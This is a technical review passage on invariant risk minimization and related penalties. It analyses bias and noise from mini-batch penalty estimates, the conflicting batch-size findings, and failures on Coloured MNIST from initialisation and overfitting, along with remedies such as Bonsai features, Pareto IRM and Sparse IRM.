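With three environments, adding spurious dimensions made every method perform worse on Examples 3 and 3s. IRM can handle at most two spurious dimensions in these examples because there are only three environments.

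*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) tries to make up for missing environments by extrapolating the IRMv1 penalty beyond the training distributions. It reports improvements in small simulations with structural equations and in overparameterised models. If the extrapolation only recombines the penalties of the training environments, it cannot help in Example 3 with five or fewer environments, because the stable spurious combination has zero penalty in each of them, and so any weighted sum of its penalties is also zero.

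The data may still contain the missing information in another form. Wang and colleagues modified Example 3 so that the standard deviation of the spurious features varied between 0.1 and 0.3 across environments. ISR-Cov, which compares covariances, then matched the oracle with two or more environments, including in the rotated version. The performance of IRMv1 and the other methods changed little.

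## Estimating the penalty from mini-batches: noise, bias and the dispute over batch size

Aubin and colleagues could use the whole training set for every update because their test problems were small. Large networks usually train on mini-batches, with a new random sample for each update, so each update uses only an estimate of the penalty. Computing the penalty directly from the mini-batch gives an estimate that is too high on average, and the error grows with the number of environments that share a batch.

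### Why the plain estimate is too high

Let $h_i$ be the derivative of example $i$'s loss with respect to the dummy scale. Within one environment, $h_i$ has mean $g$ and variance $s^2$, and the IRMv1 penalty is $g^2$. If the batch contains $n_e$ examples from that environment, their average $\hat g$ has variance $s^2/n_e$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g^2] = g^2 + \frac{s^2}{n_e}.$$

When $E$ environments share a batch of $B$ examples equally, each has $n_e = B/E$ examples and the average bias is $E s^2/B$. With $s^2 = 1$ and $B = 1{,}000$, the average bias is 0.002 for two environments and 0.1 for a hundred.

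The bias would be harmless if it were a constant, but $s^2$ depends on the model. With the logistic loss and an output $\varphi$ (the predicted log-odds), $h = (\sigma(\varphi) - y)\,\varphi$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $y$ is 0 or 1. If the label is 1 with probability $p$ for a given input, the variance of $h$ for that input is

$$p(1-p)\,\varphi^2.$$

On noisy labels, the bias therefore acts like a penalty on large outputs, whether they come from invariant or spurious features.

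The effect can be large in Coloured MNIST, where a quarter of the labels are flipped. A classifier that reads only the digit should output ±1.10, which gives $s^2 = 0.23$. If $\lambda$ is large and each environment contributes fewer than about 28 examples to a batch, the expected objective no longer has a minimum near 1.10, and its only remaining minimum is at an output of almost zero. With a batch of 1,000, this happens when there are 36 or more environments.

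The bias can also exceed the true IRMv1 penalty. Suppose a classifier uses only colour, which matches the label in 90% of the examples in one environment and 80% in the other, and its output is optimal for the pooled data. The penalty is $0.0025\,\varphi^2$ in each environment, and the average bias is $0.125\,\varphi^2/n_e$. The two are equal at 50 examples per environment, so if a batch of 1,000 is split evenly among such environments, the bias exceeds the penalty when there are more than 20 of them.

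### Removing the bias leaves the noise

The remedy from the original IRM paper is to multiply gradients from two independent mini-batches. If each contains half of the environment's $n_e$ examples and $\hat g_1$ and $\hat g_2$ are the two averages, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g_1 \hat g_2] = g^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat g_1 \hat g_2) = \frac{4 g^2 s^2}{n_e} + \frac{4 s^4}{n_e^2}.$$

The product equals $g^2$ on average, but near invariance, where $g$ is almost zero, its standard deviation is $2s^2/n_e$. With $s^2 = 1$ and ten examples per environment, that is 0.2, so $g$ has to exceed 0.45 before the signal $g^2$ is larger than the noise. At $g = 0$ the product is negative about half the time, even though the squared gradient it estimates cannot be negative.

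Arjovsky and colleagues give a slightly different formula, which pairs single examples from the two batches and adds up the products. Averaged over the pairs, this estimate is also unbiased, but its standard deviation near invariance is $s^2\sqrt{2/n_e}$. At 500 examples per environment, that is about 16 times the standard deviation from multiplying the two batch averages.

Using every pair of different examples is better than either. The estimate

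$$\frac{\left(\sum_i h_i\right)^2 - \sum_i h_i^2}{n_e(n_e-1)}$$

is unbiased, costs hardly more than the plain square, and has a standard deviation of about $1.4\,s^2/n_e$ near invariance. That is as noisy as the plain square and no more.

Averaging over environments reduces the noise, but not by enough to make up for the smaller share of the batch that each environment gets. For the product of two half-batch averages, the noise in the average penalty is $2s^2\sqrt{E}/B$. With $s^2 = 1$ and $B = 1{,}000$:

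| Environments | Examples from each | Bias of the plain estimate | Noise of the product, one environment | Noise of the product, average over environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The bias grows with $E$, while the noise of the average grows only with $\sqrt E$, so removing the bias matters more when there are many environments. After the bias is removed, the noise can still hide a violation in a single environment. If one environment out of a hundred has $g^2 = 1$ and the rest have zero, the average penalty is 0.01, which is half the size of the noise.

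Some versions of IRM replace the dummy scale with a full classifier and penalise its whole gradient, which has one component per weight. With $k$ uncorrelated components of variance $s^2$, the bias becomes $k s^2/n_e$ and the noise becomes $2 s^2\sqrt{k}/n_e$. A classifier with 390 weights would have 390 times the bias and about 20 times the noise of a single scale. The full gradient also detects violations that a single scale misses, so the signal may grow too.

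V-REx squares differences between average losses, so its penalty is inflated in the same way. If single losses have variance $\tau^2$, the variance across environments is overestimated by $(E-1)\tau^2/B$ on average. With $\tau^2 = 1$ and $B = 1{,}000$, that is 0.001 for two environments and 0.099 for a hundred. In the colour classifier example, the V-REx penalty is also $0.0025\,\varphi^2$, and the bias reaches that size at 25 examples per environment rather than 50. Computing each environment's loss on two half-batches and multiplying the two deviations from the mean would remove this bias as well.

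### Descent and ascent on single examples

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, looked at what IRMv1 does to one example at a time. For an environment that consists of a single example with label 1, they write the IRMv1 gradient as the ordinary gradient multiplied by

$$\alpha(\varphi) = 1 + 2\lambda\varphi\,\big[\sigma(\varphi) + \varphi\,\sigma(\varphi)(1-\sigma(\varphi)) - 1\big].$$

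Where $\alpha$ is negative, the optimiser increases the ordinary loss. At $\lambda = 100$ this happens for outputs between about 0.01 and 1.26, or predicted probabilities between 50.3% and 78%. The same hump may have trapped IRMv1 in Example 2 of the linear tests, and it pushes small outputs back towards zero. Qiao and Low observed that the loss typically did not converge in their best IRM runs. They suggest that only patterns shared by most of the data can get past this region.

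A real environment contains more than one example, and the penalty squares their average, which changes the picture. For an example with label 1 in a batch whose average derivative is $\hat g$, the factor becomes

$$1 + 2\lambda\,\hat g\,\big(1 - \varphi\,\sigma(\varphi)\big).$$

The sign now depends on $\hat g$, which all the examples from that environment share. Near invariance, $\hat g$ is mostly noise and changes sign from batch to batch. For the digit classifier on Coloured MNIST with $\lambda = 10^6$ and 512 examples per environment, the factor for a correctly labelled example has a standard deviation of about 7,400 around a mean near 1, so about half of all steps push the loss on that example up.

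The single-example analysis is still relevant to mini-batches because of the bias. If the batches come from a fixed dataset much larger than a batch, the expected plain penalty is

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{n_e}\Big)\,\bar h^2 + \frac{1}{n_e}\,\overline{h^2},$$

where the bars are averages over all the environment's training examples. The second term is the average of the penalties that Qiao and Low analysed. It enters the objective with weight $\lambda/n_e$, and it can reverse gradients once that weight exceeds about 3.8. In a full-batch run this term is absent, since the penalty is simply $\bar h^2$.

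For V-REx, Qiao and Low find a similar reversal for whole environments. The gradient of environment $e$'s loss $R^e$ has the factor

$$\frac{1}{E}\big[1 + 2\lambda(R^e - \bar R)\big],$$

with $\bar R$ the mean loss, so an environment whose loss is below average by more than $1/(2\lambda)$ undergoes gradient ascent. At $\lambda = 100$ the threshold is 0.005. In two environments with 512 examples each, sampling noise alone would push one of them past that threshold in roughly three steps out of four, even if the digit classifier had exactly the same true loss in both.

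They interpret the reversal as protection against memorising wrong labels. On Coloured MNIST with 25% label noise and a long run of 20,000 steps, ERM memorised the noisy labels, while IRM and V-REx with strong penalties mostly did not, even though memorising every label would also have minimised both of their objectives, with zero loss in every environment. The benefit did not carry over reliably to photographs. With 10% label noise on a dataset of celebrity faces split into two environments, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 65.4% for ERM, 62.4% for IRM and 69.9% for V-REx. On a similar bird dataset, the figures were 64.6%, 63.3% and 66.6%, respectively.

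### Evidence that larger batches help

Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, trained IRM and V-REx on three versions of Coloured MNIST: one close to the original, one where digit frequencies also differed between environments, and one where label frequencies did. They used batches of 4,096 for these two methods and 256 for the others, because both penalties were sensitive to batch size. When they compared several batch sizes with the same number of updates, larger batches generally gave more stable training and better results. They suspect the sensitivity arises because IRM's squared gradient and V-REx's variance are higher-order statistics of the batch.

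IRM still failed on the second version when the batches were larger. The data were sufficient to find a better solution. Because colour and digit have only 20 combinations, Federici and colleagues could minimise the dependence between label and environment directly, without IRM's penalty, and this reduced the test error. The network trained with IRM ended up far from that solution. A convolutional network gave similar results, so the architecture is probably not the cause.

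They give two possible reasons. IRMv1 is weaker than the condition it replaces, so the network may have reached a point that satisfies IRMv1 and still uses colour. Or the penalty's gradient may have become too small to change the representation. This gradient quickly went to zero as $\lambda$ rose during training, and larger batches reduced its variance but did not make it larger.

This is expected of a squared quantity, because the gradient of $g^2$ is $2g\,\nabla g$, which vanishes along with $g$, while the noise in $\hat g$ stays at $s/\sqrt{n_e}$. The signal exceeds this noise in a single step only if $n_e$ is larger than $s^2/g^2$. With $s^2 = 0.23$, that means about 2,300 examples per environment at $g = 0.01$ and 230,000 at $g = 0.001$, more than MNIST contains. Many small steps can average out some of the noise, but only if the learning rate is low enough.

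The second version was also harder for the estimator. One training environment was three times as common as the other, so a batch of 4,096 contained about 3,072 examples from the first and 1,024 from the second. For the same $s^2$, this imbalance raises the average bias by a third. The evidence of a violation was also weaker, because the label and the environment shared 0.0059 nats of information given colour and digit, compared with 0.0085 in the original version.

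### Evidence that smaller batches help

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, came to the opposite conclusion. Earlier work on Coloured MNIST had mostly followed the original IRM code and used all 50,000 training examples in every update. Zhang and colleagues compared this with batches of 1,024 for seven methods. These included IRMv1, V-REx and Fishr, as well as IRMv0, which penalises the gradient of a full classifier, and IRM-Game, which gives each environment its own classifier and averages their predictions.

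They also tried three techniques for large batches. The first scales the learning rate with the batch size after a warm-up phase, the second adapts it layer by layer, and the third, sharpness-aware minimisation, penalises solutions whose loss rises steeply when the weights change slightly. Average accuracies over 19 test environments, in which colour disagrees with the label in 5% to 95% of the examples, were:

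| Training | IRMv1 | IRMv0 | IRM-Game | V-REx | Mean of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full batch | 67.13 | 65.39 | 65.69 | 67.42 | 67.02 |
| Full batch, scaled learning rate | 67.31 | 66.42 | 65.82 | 67.53 | 67.25 |
| Full batch, layer-wise rate | 67.44 | 66.76 | 65.47 | 67.59 | 67.34 |
| Full batch, sharpness-aware | 67.79 | 66.99 | 66.23 | 67.82 | 67.63 |
| Batch of 1,024 | 68.33 | 68.37 | 67.73 | 68.42 | 68.44 |

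Small batches did best for every method. The gap between the best and worst test environment also shrank, from 3.4 to 2.0 points for IRMv1 and from 4.7 to 1.3 for IRMv0. Results on a version with clothing images were similar. Standard deviations over ten runs were 0.2 to 0.4 points, so most of the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the paper gives two different full-batch values for Fishr (67.88 and 67.49).

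The smaller batch closed only about a fifth of the gap between IRMv1 and the greyscale oracle, which reached 73.4%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the noise of small batches, which helps an optimiser leave poor local minima. They plotted the loss around two trained IRMv1 models and found a flatter region around the one trained with small batches. But they plotted the loss on test data, without the penalty, so the plots cannot show whether the full-batch run was stuck in a local minimum of its training objective.

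### Can both results be right?

The two experiments differ in almost every setting that matters for the estimate:

| | Federici and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, full batch | Zhang and colleagues, small batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 4,096 in the main runs | 50,000 | 1,024 |
| Updates | 25,000 | 500 | about 9,800 |
| Final $\lambda$ for IRM | 440 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Colours and labels | redrawn at each use | fixed | fixed |
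| Main measure | cross-entropy | accuracy | accuracy |

The simplest explanation for the disagreement is the number of updates. Federici and colleagues held it constant, and larger batches did better. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the small-batch runs made about 20 times as many updates as the full-batch runs, and none of the three large-batch techniques adds updates by itself. Zhang and colleagues also tuned the penalty weight, warm-up and learning rate for small batches, while the full-batch runs kept the settings suggested for IRMv1. This would affect IRMv0 most, because it was new and had no settings of its own, and it did gain the most from small batches. The comparison is still fair to the full batch in terms of computation, since the full-batch runs processed 25 million examples and the small-batch runs 10 million.

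The results also need not conflict because the studies used different ranges of batch sizes. A batch of 4,096 is large in one study but would be small in the other. If the best size for two environments is in the low thousands, increasing the batch size helps up to that point and hurts beyond it.

If both studies used the plain square, the bias may have been a useful regulariser in one and a harmful one in the other. In the small-batch runs, the single-example term had a weight of $10^6/512$, or about 2,000, far above the 3.8 needed to reverse gradients. This term, which was absent from the full-batch runs, would have discouraged the network from memorising flipped labels. Federici and colleagues drew new colours and labels each time they used an image, so there were no fixed errors to memorise and the bias could only do harm.

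The damage would have depended on the batch size. The digit classifier's cross-entropy is 0.56, which is 0.13 lower than the 0.69 of a constant prediction. At $\lambda = 440$, the bias adds 0.05 to the classifier's expected objective with a batch of 4,096 and 0.78 with a batch of 256. On the original version, the constant prediction has the lower expected objective for any batch below about 1,500.

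At $\lambda = 10^6$ and a batch of 1,024, the same calculation gives a penalty of about 440, so the expected objective strongly favours tiny outputs. Accuracy would not reveal this, because a network that outputs 0.001 instead of 1.10 makes the same classifications, but its cross-entropy is close to 0.69. The same small-batch model could therefore look good by Zhang and colleagues' measure and bad by Federici and colleagues'.

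IRM-Game's result suggests that the bias doesn't explain the whole benefit of small batches. IRM-Game has no squared penalty, and therefore no such bias, but it still gained two points. More updates, better settings or an escape from poor minima could explain that gain. Training IRMv1 at a batch size of 1,024 with both the plain and the unbiased estimate would measure how much the bias contributes. Giving the full-batch runs 9,800 updates would measure the effect of training length.

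The different versions of Coloured MNIST are a less likely explanation, because Federici and colleagues report that larger batches helped on all three, including the one closest to the original.

The case for small batches also rests on experiments with very few environments. When Zhang and colleagues added a third training environment, with a colour-label mismatch of 15% between the existing 10% and 20%, the accuracy of all seven methods fell by 0.7 to 1.8 points, with IRMv1 falling from 68.3% to 67.1%. If the batch size stayed at 1,024, each environment's share fell from 512 examples to about 341, which increases the bias by half, though the intermediate environment also adds little information about colour. With a hundred environments, the same batch would contain about ten examples from each.

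## Coloured MNIST with different starting points, penalty weights and network sizes

Training on full batches removes mini-batch noise, but the result on Coloured MNIST still depends heavily on where training starts. Networks with random initial weights fail to learn the digits properly, and networks that start at the correct solution move away from it.

### The task

In Coloured MNIST, digits 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 the other. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so even a classifier that recognises every digit scores only 75%. The two training environments have 25,000 images each. The colour agrees with the label in 80% of the images in one and 90% in the other, but in only 10% at test time.

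A classifier that uses only the colour therefore gets 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images right. The best classifier for the pooled training data uses both features, but it follows the colour whenever the two disagree, so it has the same accuracies. Its cross-entropy is 0.35, compared with 0.56 for the digit classifier, and its average IRMv1 penalty is 0.0033. The digit classifier has the lower training objective only when the penalty weight $\lambda$ exceeds about 62. Published experiments usually use values between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

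### Starting from random weights

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, compared nine methods on this task, including IRMv1, V-REx, IGA and Fishr. Their network had two hidden layers of 390 units. They first trained it with ERM for 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 epochs, then switched to the method under test, with five penalty weights for each. Nearly all the methods used full batches, so for them an epoch was a single update. They chose the penalty weight and stopping time using test accuracy, which makes the results optimistic.

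Without pre-training, all nine methods failed at all five penalty weights. Pre-training helped, but the best number of epochs followed no consistent pattern, and too many epochs could lower accuracy by more than 20 points. Even with the best settings, accuracy stayed below the oracle's 72.1%.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues plotted three of the penalties for a problem with two binary inputs. All three were low when the network's outputs were close to zero, as they are in a randomly initialised network before training.

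For IRMv1, one can calculate how strong this trap is. Let $\varphi$ be the network's output, $y$ the label (0 or 1) and $u_e = \mathbb{E}_e[(y-\tfrac12)\varphi]$. For small outputs the loss in environment $e$ is about $\ln 2 - u_e$ and the penalty is about $u_e^2$, so the objective is

$$\ln 2 - u_e + \lambda u_e^2.$$

When the network's outputs are near zero, the objective can fall only about $1/(4\lambda)$ below $\ln 2$. At $\lambda = 1{,}000$, that is a drop of 0.00025 from 0.6931, after which the weighted penalty grows faster than the loss falls. Becoming the digit classifier would lower the loss by 0.13, but if the network uses only the digit on the way there, the penalty peaks at 0.0041, which adds 4.1 to the objective.

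A network with tiny outputs could still classify well. The minimum inside the trap uses only the digit, since $u_e$ is the same in both environments only if colour has zero weight. But at the start of training, the loss gradient is larger for colour than for the digit (0.35 against 0.25). The penalty's condition number for these two weights is about 220, so the colour's influence then fades slowly. Starting from random weights, IRMv1 reached 54.0% accuracy.

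### Starting from the correct solution

Zhang and colleagues then trained a network on images without the misleading colour and used it as the starting point for six of the methods. They set each penalty weight to the largest value in its search range, which was 100,000 for IRMv1. Test accuracy fell with all six methods as the networks began to use colour.

They suggest that the penalties either have false solutions, like those Kamath and colleagues found, or are too weak to enforce invariance. With infinite data, neither explanation would hold for IRMv1. Under the exact probabilities, the digit classifier has the lowest loss of all nearby predictors that have zero penalty. At $\lambda = 100{,}000$, the nearest minimum of the training objective has outputs within about 0.003 of the digit classifier's ±1.10.

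This calculation therefore probably leaves out the cause. One candidate is the finite training set. The network has about 306,000 parameters and only 50,000 training images, so it can fit wrong labels one by one, while the penalty constrains just two averages. Another is the optimiser's step size, since a large $\lambda$ makes the loss very steep around the solution and a step can overshoot it. Measuring the loss separately on the images with wrong labels would show whether the network was memorising them.

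The penalties are strong enough to stop a randomly initialised network from learning, but they do not stop a network that starts at a good solution from moving away from it. Zhang and colleagues call this a dilemma between optimisation and generalisation. Changing the penalty weight alone did not solve both problems.

### Building a varied set of features first

The Bonsai algorithm gives a network useful features before any penalty is applied. It first trains a network with ERM and divides the training examples into those the network classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. It then trains a second network to minimise the larger of the two groups' losses, so this network has to do well on both groups. On Coloured MNIST, the first network relies on colour, which is little use on the examples it got wrong, so the second has to use the digit's shape. A third network learns to reproduce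 the predictions of both, with a separate linear output for each, so its hidden layers contain both kinds of feature.

The penalised methods start from these hidden layers and can either keep training them or freeze them and train only the final classifier. The table gives test accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Random start | After ERM | Bonsai features | Bonsai features, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
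| IRMv1 | 54.0 | 68.9 | 66.5 | 69.9 |
| V-REx | 53.1 | 69.3 | 70.3 | 69.9 |
| IGA | 51.8 | 50.7 | 69.4 | 70.0 |
| Fishr | 53.9 | 69.2 | 70.2 | 69.4 |
| ERM | 27.3 | 27.3 | 43.4 | 35.6 |

The gain over ordinary pre-training is one point for IRMv1 and 19 points for IGA. The comparison somewhat favours pre-training, because Zhang and colleagues also chose its length by test accuracy. ERM reached only 35.6% on the frozen features, so the penalties were still needed to make the classifier use the digit. IRMv1 did worse when it could change the features, which is consistent with the drift away from the correct solution.

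Some other methods assume that the invariant features are the second easiest to learn. One of these, PI, reached 70.9% on Coloured MNIST, but only 51.0% when the noise levels were changed so that the digit predicted the label better than the colour did. IRMv1 on frozen Bonsai features reached 80.3% on this second version.

The improvement can also come entirely from the features. On tissue images from several hospitals, ERM reached 66.6% without frozen Bonsai features and 78.2% with them, while IRMv1 reached 78.0% with the same features.

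### Raising the penalty weight late in training

Pre-training with ERM is the same as setting $\lambda$ to zero at first and raising it later. The original IRM code for Coloured MNIST uses a similar schedule, keeping $\lambda$ small early in training and then suddenly switching to a very large value. By then the network's outputs are no longer close to zero, so it has already passed the trap. But the network has also learned to use colour, and the penalty has to remove that dependence.

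The switch can disturb Adam, which divides each step by a running average of past gradient sizes. This average is far too small just after $\lambda$ jumps. With default settings and a steady gradient, Adam's steps can grow to about 6.6 times their normal size within a dozen updates. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, cleared Adam's history at the switch and found that this improved IRMv1 on Coloured MNIST, while V-REx did not need it.

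It is harder to decide how long to wait, because the network is still in the trap if the switch comes too early and may have started to memorise wrong labels if it comes late. Memorising them lowers the penalty without removing the network's reliance on colour, which could explain why long pre-training sometimes did so much damage.

### Conflicting gradients and Pareto IRM

After the switch, the gradients of the loss and the penalty often conflict. At the digit classifier, for example, the loss falls at a rate of 0.26 per unit of weight added to colour. The penalty's gradient is exactly zero there and opposes this change only once colour has some weight. Chen and colleagues report such conflicts for several penalties and over a range of penalty weights.

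They treat the loss and the penalty as separate objectives. A solution is Pareto optimal if no other solution is at least as good on every objective and better on one. Minimising the loss plus $\lambda$ times the penalty can miss some of these solutions whatever $\lambda$ is. Suppose three models have losses of 0, 0.6 and 1 and penalties of 1, 0.6 and 0. Each is Pareto optimal among the three, but the middle one never has the lowest weighted sum. The first model has a lower sum for $\lambda$ up to 1, and the last one does for larger $\lambda$.

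A better solver does not help if the invariant predictor is not Pareto optimal, as in the two-input example of Kamath and colleagues, where a false solution has zero penalty and a lower loss. Chen and colleagues therefore add the V-REx penalty as a third objective. They prove that, in this family of examples, both penalties are zero only for predictors that satisfy full IRM. The invariant input in these examples is equally reliable in every environment. If it were not, V-REx would penalise the invariant predictor too, as it does in the regression with unequal noise.

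Pareto IRM starts with ERM, then uses a solver to recompute the weights of the three objectives at every step. The solver takes a preference for each objective and looks for a point where each objective multiplied by its preference gives the same value. The preferences were 1 for the loss, $10^{10}$ for the IRMv1 penalty and $10^{12}$ for the V-REx penalty.

Meeting the preferences exactly at a loss of 0.56 would require an IRMv1 penalty of $5.6\times10^{-11}$. With 25,000 images per environment, sampling error alone gives the digit classifier a penalty of about $9\times10^{-6}$, so a network that met the target would be fitting noise. In practice, the preferences mainly make the solver reduce the penalties before the loss.

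Chen and colleagues tested the method on Coloured MNIST and on a modified version, based on the failing example of Kamath and colleagues, in which a perfect digit reader scores 90%. These are the test accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Coloured MNIST | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1 | 73.3 |
| IRMv1 | 67.3 | 76.8 |
| V-REx | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| IRMv1 and V-REx penalties, fixed weights | 65.8 | 81.6 |
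| Pareto IRM | 69.2 | 83.7 |
| Oracle | 72.2 | 86.5 |

Pareto IRM clearly outperformed IRMv1 on the modified version, but V-REx alone achieved most of that gain. Pareto IRM and V-REx differed by less than one standard deviation on both versions.

Pareto IRM's practical advantage may be that it needs less tuning. Chen and colleagues tried fixed weights of up to $10^{12}$ for both penalties, and none beat Pareto IRM. However, after pre-training, Pareto IRM used stochastic gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the changing weights. On six datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of realistic distribution shifts, Pareto IRM's average rank among nine methods was 2.17, compared with 4.50 for ERM and 7.67 for IRMv1.

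All these Coloured MNIST results depend on settings chosen with data that resemble the test environment. When Chen and colleagues instead chose settings by validation accuracy in the training environments, IRMv1 had a test accuracy of 9.9%, which is what a classifier using only colour would get. Considering the penalties as well when choosing settings raised this to 24.2%, still far below chance.

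### When the network fits every training example

An invariance penalty can only work if it is above zero when the network uses colour, which is no longer the case once the network fits all its training examples. Suppose it classifies every example correctly with an output of size $m$, called the margin here. Each example then has a logistic loss of $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, and the IRMv1 penalty in every environment is $(m/(1+e^m))^2$, as in Example 2 of the linear tests.

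| Margin $m$ | Loss | Penalty | Penalty times 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.072 | 7,200 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0011 | 110 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | $2.1\times10^{-7}$ | 0.021 |
| 20 | $2.1\times10^{-9}$ | $1.7\times10^{-15}$ | $1.7\times10^{-10}$ |

The IRMv1 penalty doesn't depend on which features produce the output. A network that uses colour for most images and memorises the exceptions could have as low a penalty as one that uses the digit's shape and memorises the wrong labels. The V-REx penalty also vanishes, because the losses in all environments approach zero and so become equal. On new images the IRMv1 penalty can be large, because the memorised exceptions don't carry over.

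*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* proves a general version of this. Let $L$ be the fastest rate at which the derivative of an environment's loss with respect to the dummy scale can change. If the total training loss is at most $\delta$ and no loss can be negative, the penalty in every environment is at most $2L\delta$. If the penalty were larger in some environment, one gradient step of size $1/L$ on the dummy scale would lower that environment's loss by more than $\delta$, making it negative.

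Adding environments does not help by itself, because the penalty is zero in each of them. It helps if the new environments bring more examples, which are harder to fit all at once. *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives precise conditions for linear regression with two environments, where the inputs contain invariant features, spurious features and pure noise. If there are more features than training examples in total, a model that uses all the features reaches zero loss and zero penalty, so the objective does not favour the invariant ones. If the spurious and noise features alone outnumber the examples, a model can reach zero loss and zero penalty without using any invariant feature. This holds regardless of how the environments differ.

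On Coloured MNIST, test accuracy rose steadily for both ERM and the oracle as the network widened from 64 to 640 hidden units. With IRMv1, test accuracy fell beyond 160 units, while training accuracy kept rising. Choosing a small network to keep the penalty effective has a drawback, because larger networks are usually easier to optimise.

### Limiting the number of features

Zhou and colleagues propose Sparse IRM, which keeps the large network but limits how many features it can use at a time. Each feature has a probability of being switched on, and these probabilities can't add up to more than $K$. Training adjusts them together with the weights. If $K$ is small enough, the network can't use all the spurious and noise features, so it can no longer reach zero loss by combining them.

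The limit applies from the start of training. An earlier method trained the full network before pruning features, but by then the network may have stopped using the invariant ones, and pruning would delete them permanently. For their linear model, Zhou and colleagues prove that with a suitable $K$, the number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features. They report accuracy gains of up to 29% over earlier methods. The method depends on choosing $K$ well, because too small a $K$ excludes invariant features and too large a $K$ lets the network memorise again.

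Bayesian IRM, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2022, addresses the same overfitting by using probability distributions over the classifier's weights instead of single fitted values. It encourages these distributions to agree across environments. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* tested Bayesian IRM and IRMv1 with ResNet-18, an image network with 11.7 million parameters. On Coloured MNIST, Bayesian IRM reached 66.5% and IRMv1 64.7%. On two datasets of ordinary pictures, Bayesian IRM was 0.8 points better than IRMv1 on one and 1.7 points worse on the other, so the benefit is modest.

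### Fitting every example can make invariance impossible

A different penalty might seem to solve the problem, since a network can fit all the training data and still be invariant in principle. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that in some high-dimensional problems no learning method can find such a solution. In their model the label $y$ is +1 or −1 and the input is

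$$x = y\,\mu_c + y\,\theta_e\,\mu_s + \text{noise},$$

where $\mu_c$ is the invariant direction, $\mu_s$ the spurious one and $\theta_e$ the strength of the spurious signal in environment $e$. There are two training environments and more dimensions than examples. A classifier's robust error is its error rate at the worst value of $\theta$ between −1 and 1.

The reason is easiest to see with $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0$. Only the part of a linear classifier that is a weighted sum of the training examples matters, because in so many dimensions any other part is almost certainly unrelated to $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$. So write

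$$w = \sum_i \beta_i\, y_i x_i.$$

Noise makes different examples almost orthogonal, so the score on a training example comes mostly from its own term in $w$. To classify every example correctly with some margin, the classifier needs every $\beta_i$ to be positive. Each example from the first environment then adds some of $\mu_s$ to $w$, and the examples from the second environment contain no spurious signal to cancel it. An invariant classifier would need the $\beta_i$ of the first environment to sum to zero, which is impossible when they are all positive.

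The robust error is at least 50% when

$$\|\mu_s\|^2 \sum_{i \in \text{env. 1}} \beta_i \ \ge\ \|\mu_c\|^2 \sum_{i} \beta_i.$$

With 800 examples from the first environment, 100 from the second, equal $\beta_i$ and a spurious signal twice as strong as the invariant one, the left side is about 3.6 times the right.

According to the theorem, for suitable signal strengths and a large enough dimension, any method that separates the training data with a given margin, however small, has a robust error of at least 50%, with probability at least 99%. An invariant classifier, $w = \mu_c$, fits all the data, but the data do not contain enough information to tell it apart from other classifiers. Wald and colleagues do not claim that this happens in every high-dimensional problem, and their proof covers only linear classifiers.

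The simulations used the sample sizes above and compared ERM with IRMv1, V-REx and three other methods. In low dimensions, the penalised methods had clearly lower robust errors than ERM. As the dimension grew, they all reached perfect training accuracy and their advantage shrank, until IRMv1 gave practically the same results as ERM.

Wald and colleagues give an algorithm that succeeds in the same model. It fits one classifier per environment on half of the data. On the other half, it combines the two classifiers using two weights, chosen so that the average score of the positive examples is the same in both environments. When $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0$, this constraint gives the first classifier a weight close to zero. The second stage adjusts only two numbers, so it cannot fit every example, and the constraint still limits the solution. In the simulations, the algorithm remained robust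 as the dimension grew. Freezing the Bonsai features may help for a similar reason, because the penalty then acts on a few hundred weights instead of 306,000.

Another experiment tested the idea on photographs of birds, penalising the difference in false negative rates between land and water backgrounds. For a single linear classifier, the penalty stopped working at about 1,000 features, where the classifier began to fit all the training data. In the two-stage version, the penalty reduced the difference by 20% on average, whatever the number of features.

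### Extrapolated penalties

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* keeps a single training stage and changes the penalty. The IRMv1 penalty squares the average of the single examples' derivatives $h_i$. The new penalty averages their squares:

$$J_e = \mathbb{E}_e\big[h_i^2\big].$$

Because $J_e$ is a plain average over the data, a weighted sum of the $J_e$ is the penalty for a mixture of the environments. Negative weights then stand for hypothetical environments beyond the training data. If no weight may fall below $\alpha_{\min}$, the worst such mixture has the penalty

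$$(1-\alpha_{\min}E)\,\max_e J_e + \alpha_{\min}\sum_e J_e.$$

A second version uses the sum of the $J_e$ plus a multiple of their variance.

With $\alpha_{\min} = -1$ and two environments, the formula gives the worst environment a net weight of 2 and the other a weight of −1. With a hundred environments, the worst one gets a net weight of 100, so most of the gradient comes from a single environment, and the worst environment may change from one step to the next. The experiments used at most five environments.

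The new penalty does not solve the problem of networks that fit every example, because all the $h_i$ then approach zero and so does $J_e$. The penalty is also not zero at the correct solution. It is about 0.23 for the digit classifier on Coloured MNIST, entirely because of the wrong labels, and almost zero for a network with tiny outputs. The same quantity biases IRMv1 on mini-batches, so some of the penalty's effect may come from discouraging large outputs and memorisation.

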